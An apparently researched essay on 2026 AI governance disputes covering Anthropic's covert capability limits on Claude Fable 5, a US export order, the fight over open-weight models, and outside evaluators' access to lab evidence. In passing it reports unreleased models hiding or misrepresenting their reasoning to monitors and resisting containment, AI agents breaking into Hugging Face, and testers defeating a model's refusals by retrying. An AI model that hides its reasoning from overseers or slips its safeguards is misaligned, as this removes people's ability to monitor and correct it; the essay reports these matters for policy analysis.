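Goldman (2026) reported other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease increasingly involves building AI. Goldman wrote that the critics included safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic.

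Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, challenged the safety argument itself. He said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the most advanced AI would continue to improve and the gap in power would grow. The system card does describe Anthropic's own researchers using Mythos 5. Bostrom's argument about races is a reply to Howard only if Anthropic would use its lead for safety work, and Anthropic gave outsiders no way to check that.

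*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on LessWrong, considered the restriction legitimate whether Anthropic's motive was competition, safety or both, but called the original concealment a serious mistake. The newsletter The Batch opposed the restriction in *Behold Mythos!*, arguing that customers should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose, including competing with its maker. It compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software on Windows.

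The commercial motive is harder to separate from the safety motive here than it was with GPT-4, because a rule against helping competitors serves both. But neither motive required Anthropic to deceive its customers, and it ended the concealment within days while keeping the restriction.

### Experiments that nobody could trust

A hidden safeguard is particularly bad for research because it distorts measurements without researchers knowing. Suppose Fable 5 would normally solve 80% of the 200 programming tasks in a team's test. If the safeguard affects 20 of those tasks and halves the success rate on them, the number solved falls from 160 to 152, or 76%. The team would probably not suspect interference from a drop of four percentage points, but it could easily change which of two models scores higher.

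The damage could reach work that was not about Claude. A student might ask Fable 5 to write the code for two training methods and then compare them. If the classifier flagged the request for only one method, that method would get worse code and might lose the comparison for this reason alone. Repeating the experiment would not help if the classifier flagged the same request each time.

The safeguard also put safety research at risk. Anthropic stated in the system card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. An outsider who tried to check this with Fable 5 would have asked it to do the kind of work that the safeguard weakened, and the poor answers would have seemed to confirm the claim.

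A visible safeguard also affects results, but researchers can account for it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could explain at least part of the difference because it knew that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials.

The secret version was in use for only a few days, so it probably spoiled few experiments, but the loss of trust may last longer. Researchers already knew that a company could change a closed model without notice. Anthropic had now shown that it might also deliberately weaken the model for particular users. Lambert welcomed the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

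### The apology and the limits that remained

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, a day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company rewrote the system card the next day. The table compares the two versions of the safeguard.

| | Version of 9 June | Version that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers a flagged request | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8, or none |
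| What the user learns | Nothing | That the safeguard has acted |
| What a researcher can do | Nothing, since weakened answers look normal | Exclude the affected answers or report them separately |
| Requests flagged by mistake | Very few, according to Anthropic | More, at least at first |
| How easily people can probe it | With difficulty | More easily |

Under the revised rules for Fable 5, users can see when a request is restricted on any of the four subjects. In Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model answers instead, and the user sees which model has answered. Developers who connect their software directly to the model receive a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. Vetted users can apply for fuller access to Mythos 5 for beneficial work in biology, while approved partners use it for cyber defence. The June document does not cover the models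 Anthropic has released since.

Anthropic also keeps users' requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers for up to 30 days so that its safeguards can work, and for up to two years if it suspects a violation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason. Researchers with confidential data or unpublished ideas may have the same concern.

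The change did not satisfy critics of the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said the original policy had felt like a declaration that only Anthropic could be trusted to do AI research. Making the limit visible removes the deception, but Anthropic still decides which researchers get help from its best model.

### The government's order of 12 June

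On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government took that decision away from Anthropic by requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to impose a licence requirement on a particular company. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

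Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers to make sure it complied with the US order, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. American researchers therefore lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The company had acknowledged in its system card that breaking these safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order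 limiting foreign access* reports Anthropic's argument that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all companies from releasing new frontier models.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Schneier had wanted decisions about such models to involve more than one company. The order met that condition but provided neither the shared evidence nor the public consultation he had also wanted. Anthropic, like outside researchers since April, could not examine the evidence behind a restriction that affected its work.

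The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It withdrew the order completely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The restriction had lasted 18 days. A research group that depended on Fable 5 would have had to stop work or switch models mid-project, while a group running a model whose weights it had downloaded could have continued.

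### Models that may never leave the companies

Understanding AI raised the possibility in April that Anthropic would begin to reserve its best models for itself. By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about that possibility. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely.

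These sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was for the companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only products based on them.

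With two dozen sources, Mills was probably not reporting the fears of a few isolated dissenters, but the number of sources does not show what share of the staff agreed. Outsiders could not examine the evidence because the sources were anonymous and the models secret, though they could see some of what the models had done. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Other researchers can check such a proof line by line without access to the model, but they would need access to study how the model found it or to test whether the model is safe.

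OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt Anthropic, but added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since the models involved had not been on sale.

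## The fight over limiting open-weight models in 2026

In June the US government took two closed models offline by sending Anthropic a letter. It cannot do this to a model whose weights are already on other people's computers, and by July the best of those models were Chinese. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than its competitors.

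### What officials were considering

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that parts of the administration were reviving the idea of restricting Chinese models. In 2025, officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked four such plans:

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence.
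- Security agencies would issue a warning to discourage companies from using the models.
- An executive order would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against the models.

Axios relied on anonymous sources, who disagreed about how far the government would go. One expected procurement rules, threats and public pressure, which could make companies drop the models without a formal ban.

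Rivalry with China was the best documented of officials' motives. Three months before Kimi K3, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In July, officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as vital to open development and condemned only the covert, industrial kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that practised it.

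It is unclear whether Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that several people he had asked could not see how this was possible in the time available. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3 and was offline for about half that time. Moonshot could still have used its answers in a late stage of training.

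The safety motive for limiting open-weight models was mainly concern about hacking, and Kimi K3 gave little reason for that concern. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that the model was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. Its successors might be better at it, but that possibility was not a reason to act in a hurry.

The White House adviser David Sacks suspected a third motive, protecting American companies from competition. He wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. A source told Axios that those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months.

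Limits on use do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal would download the weights anyway. If American companies could no longer use Kimi, Moonshot would lose customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain some. Such limits do make sense against a hidden backdoor, which would harm the company running the model.

### The industry's letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July as an open letter from 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Most of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among sellers of models, chips and cloud services, and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

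The signatories also argued on safety grounds that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more researchers can find and fix weaknesses when the weights are public. They added that closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it concludes that governments should tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm would be reasonable for a product that its maker could recall, but open weights might be widely copied before any harm was demonstrated.

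The signatories asked for computing power for researchers, shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted legislators to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Shepard (2026) noted that the letter did not mention China and that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. OpenAI could sign without contradicting itself because the letter did not reject safety testing and OpenAI had released an open model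 of its own. The letter had 77 signatories by the time Anthropic replied, according to PPC Land. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250, including Amazon and SpaceX.

Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. But a company's decision on whether to sign did not necessarily reflect its employees' views. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

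### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because those he feared were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

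His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger didn't depend on whether the government published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second concern was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones for these problems, because developers can't easily add safeguards, monitor users or withdraw the model.

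Amodei made three demands:

- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release. Less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

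He agreed with much of the letter, including its call for targeted laws on distillation. He disputed its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted tests to answer such questions before release.

Amodei rejected the policy that would have most directly protected Anthropic's sales. This is weak evidence against the accusation that he was only defending the company's business, because he was responding to that accusation in public and his first two demands would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

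### Would testing amount to a ban?

In the full headline of his Techdirt piece, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes [open models] good". He expected open models to become shared infrastructure, like the Linux operating system, and thought restrictions would ensure that the world built on non-American ones. He also thought it hypocritical of Anthropic to complain about copying after paying a large settlement over pirated books.

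The criticism does not apply to most models. Controls on chips and distillation would not take away weights that people already have, and a small university model would not need testing. But the criticism is a serious objection to the third demand. Testers of an open model have to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards, so it must be safe without them. A closed model with the same abilities could pass because its developer monitors users and blocks requests. Above some level of capability, the test would therefore prevent the release of open models but not closed ones.

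More models would reach that level each year. An open developer could avoid this only by making a model without the dangerous abilities, for example by filtering its training data. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules as another promising approach. Without such methods, mandatory testing could become a ban on the most capable open models, even if Anthropic doesn't call it one.

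### Industrial and academic objections

The organised opposition came from industry. Companies and investors signed the letter, along with a few nonprofits such as the research group EleutherAI, but no university did. In the 2024 fight over SB 1047, by contrast, professors wrote at length on both sides. They had the text of a bill to argue about then, whereas in July 2026 there were only reports of what officials might do.

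Some researchers did object in their own names. Nathan Lambert, who had criticised Fable 5's hidden safeguard, wrote an op-ed with Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected. They published it themselves on 19 June, four weeks before Kimi K3, after many media outlets had turned it down. Lambert and Xu (2026) argued in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open source had grown out of universities, that students everywhere learn from it, and that open-weight models were the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI. They cited Fable 5's safeguard as an example of monopoly power. They thought that if Chinese labs led in open models, America should invest in its own.

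They were less persuasive on security. They accepted that open models near the frontier were worth monitoring, but relied on the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This works for software because people can read the code and everyone can install the corrected version. Nobody can read billions of weights the way they read code, and a researcher who corrects a dangerous behaviour corrects only one copy, so an attacker can keep the old one.

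Lambert had some connection to the industry campaign, since his newsletter, Interconnects AI, later signed the letter. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, made a simpler academic case to Axios, saying that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open weights more freely than closed models. His objection does not depend on open models being safer, or on whether the companies that signed the letter did so for money.

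AISI also warns about open weights, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports him on this point, noting that some safety research, including the institute's own, requires the weights.

### The safety case for limits

The strongest argument for limits is that a release is permanent. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can block particular requests, ban users or shut it down. As AISI explains, a developer that publishes weights loses all these options for good. A government that delays a release too long can still allow it later, but it cannot undo a release it allowed too early.

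Existing open models also have weak safeguards to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with an older Claude model.

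This supports testing each capable model before its release, though it doesn't show that Kimi K3 was too dangerous to publish. It also gives the letter's signatories a reason to say, before an attack happens, what evidence would persuade them.

### How far open models lag behind

The case for limits also depends on how soon an open model will match a closed one that a company has withheld. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the research group's estimates, including one for hacking from 16 October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay in days on 3 December. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks.

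| Estimate | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
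| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The lag also changes with every release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, with its weights due by 4 November, only one closed model scored higher on the index that Willison (2026) cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Within weeks, developers of closed models released stronger ones. Lambert, writing in Interconnects AI, has described open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

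These estimates leave out models that companies keep internal, so the distance from the most capable models in existence is probably greater.

### What a few months are worth

For software, a six-month lag is useful but short. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, so open models six or seven months behind it would have matched it in October or November. But Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, so open models that kept to the old trend would not match it until May or June 2027, give or take several months.

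Volunteers who maintain free software may need all of that time. At their pace in the first 45 days of Anthropic's programme, they would have needed more than ten months to fix the serious flaws it had already reported to them. They probably became faster, but they were also receiving new reports.

A security fix doesn't protect users until they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did so after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. Publishing code openly usually helps defenders, but in this case it also showed the attacker where the flaws were.

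The same lag helps much less in biology, if Amodei is right that defences take years. A few months would cover only a small part of the work, and a company would have to withhold its model again and again while others caught up. In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made the argument about withholding irrelevant. That conclusion is too strong for hacking, where months of repairs can matter, but it is a fair warning against expecting withholding to keep an ability from attackers permanently.

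One country's rules could do little to keep open-weight models from attackers. If the United States forbade its own developers to publish weights, attackers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's figures was 84 days ahead of the best American open model. The ban would deprive American researchers of domestic open models while barely hindering attackers.

The lag can change, however. If Chinese labs rely partly on answers from closed American models, a company that withholds a model from the public also keeps it from those labs, so they take longer to match it.

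### What export controls can reach

The lawyer Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. June's order could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic ran both models, but it went too far because the company could not check every user's nationality in real time.

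The useful points at which to limit an open model come before publication, and the most obvious is access to computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced American chips in foreign data centres, which Chinese companies had been able to rent without importing any chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

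The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said that the usual six months between its major releases could become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A model that is three months behind closed models at release will be nine months behind just before a successor arrives six months later, and fifteen if the successor takes a year, assuming that closed models keep improving and no other open developer releases a better model in the meantime.

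Z.ai's next flagship was also late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's new defences, which Anthropic says cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic admitted that the defences could also disrupt legitimate users.

Neither approach affects weights that are already public. Both also slow a Chinese lab's development of harmless models as much as dangerous ones, so they address Amodei's concern about military rivalry better than his concern about misuse.

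### American policy in December 2026

As of early December, the United States has no general ban on publishing or downloading open-weight models. The White House's August framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought officials seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

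The table sets out the other measures. The two bills had not become law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Americans' access to the models of listed Chinese labs | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", and of software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
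| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Defense Department use of named Chinese labs' models and their derivatives | Proposed |
| Chip rule | Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

The House bill has an exception for security research. The defence bill counts a model as a derivative if its weights come substantially from a restricted one, for instance through fine-tuning. A university group could still build on a DeepSeek model, but the Defense Department could not use the result.

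A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

Amodei's demand for mandatory testing has made the least progress. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation.

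## Risk evidence that outside evaluators may see but not publish

The safety testing that Dario Amodei wants to make mandatory works only if someone outside the company can see the evidence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access to their internal systems and records. These evaluators see far more than academics do, but the companies can still cut material from what the evaluators publish.

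### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. If each model helps to build the next, capabilities could grow faster than safety researchers or governments can respond.

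According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work on the estimate occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees got access to them. The dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

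Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Progress that took a year at the old rate would take about nine months at 1.3 times that rate and four months at 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

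METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, other factors alone would have raised it by only about 20%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

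Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. METR listed the kinds of material it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

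Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considered the central finding significant, and noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That reading is reasonable, but readers who want to know whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 3 lack much of the evidence that METR used to decide.

### Two versions of the August report

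METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

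The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

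Anthropic's public statement was not false, but readers would have found it more reassuring than the private estimate behind it. The danger of speeding up other developers can justify withholding a method, but it doesn't justify rounding an estimate to make it sound safer, since it is hard to see how a rival could have used a plain "about two" to build a better model.

### When the evidence is also the hazard

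In most of the earlier disputes, a developer could in principle withhold what was dangerous and still publish evidence of the danger. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but released samples of its writing. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview private but could describe the software flaws the model had found once they were fixed.

With accelerating research, the two are much harder to separate. To show convincingly that AI is speeding up the development of AI, a company would have to reveal how quickly its algorithms are improving, what the remaining bottlenecks are and when it expects to overcome them. Competitors would want this information to decide what to try next, so publishing it might speed up AI development further. But if the company withholds the evidence, governments have to rely largely on one evaluator's word when deciding whether to slow AI down. No software patch can make the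 information harmless, although it presumably becomes less valuable as other companies catch up.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason METR reported without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other labs how to go faster. As with GPT-4 and Fable 5, a commercial motive and a safety motive would both lead to withholding the information, so the redactions are poor evidence of either.

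Readers had lost much less to earlier redactions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of the "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of it had affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment was different, probably because it was about the research process itself.

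Some evidence suggests that companies can publish more than they usually do. Later in November, OpenAI released the record of its pretraining loss even though this helped competitors, and Anthropic then released its own figures. These releases suggest that measures of speed are easier to publish than details of methods. They do not show that the redactions were unnecessary, since a loss curve reveals how fast a company is progressing but little about how it does so.

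### Who may redact, delay or veto

On 15 October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic announced a more lasting arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

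Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

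In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
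| Who has access | Six METR employees, on terms close to those of Anthropic's own staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Who may delay | Anthropic in practice, for as long as it takes to review a text for redactions | OpenAI can request delays |
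| Who may veto | Anthropic cannot | The assessors publish independently |

Both are better terms than evaluators had only weeks earlier. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, taken from the system card. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR had used the model for ten business days and otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

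The absence of a veto is valuable because it prevents a company from burying a report it dislikes. But the company may still be able to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, leaving readers unable to confirm or dispute it. How much the October terms improve on this depends on what "narrow" means in practice. The right to disclose redactions helps protect readers, who otherwise would not know that anything important was missing.

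Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody else can repeat an evaluator's interview with an Anthropic researcher or analysis of a confidential data set.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the most developed argument for openness about risk. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. She thought people were talking too much about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to verify or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wanted outside investigators to work like scientists instead, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Readers could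 then assess the risk without relying on METR's judgement, though they would still have to trust it not to lie.

She gave three reasons. First, companies cannot agree on safety standards until they know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, and telling one another privately is socially and legally difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set the standards, and their incentives would be different because a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less from going faster. Third, the public could evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

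Cotra accepted that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard.

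In July she had considered a far more radical idea. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, had proposed that the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together, centred on "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

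In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) argued for transparency from her experience with the Frontier Risk Report. METR had to explain in advance how each question related to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but it could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", so it had little chance of finding a danger it had not already imagined. Lawyers and communications staff then checked the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. When the redactions were finished and others could join the discussion, new considerations came up immediately.

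With full transparency, outsiders could notice unexpected problems and discuss them with anybody. They could see for themselves whether a company followed a rule. A company would also find it much harder to train secret loyalties into a system that governments and armies rely on.

### The case against

Cotra acknowledged that the main drawbacks of total transparency are that it would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China. She expected the world would probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

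Her first reason for openness also supports the best objection to it. She observes that competitors learn about one another's work mainly from public documents, so a detailed account of how a company monitors its models would spread good safety practice. But a detailed account of how it made its research faster would spread just as well. Bostrom's spillover condition, that openness about safety is good so long as it does not reveal too much else, applies here again. It usually holds for monitoring but often fails for research acceleration.

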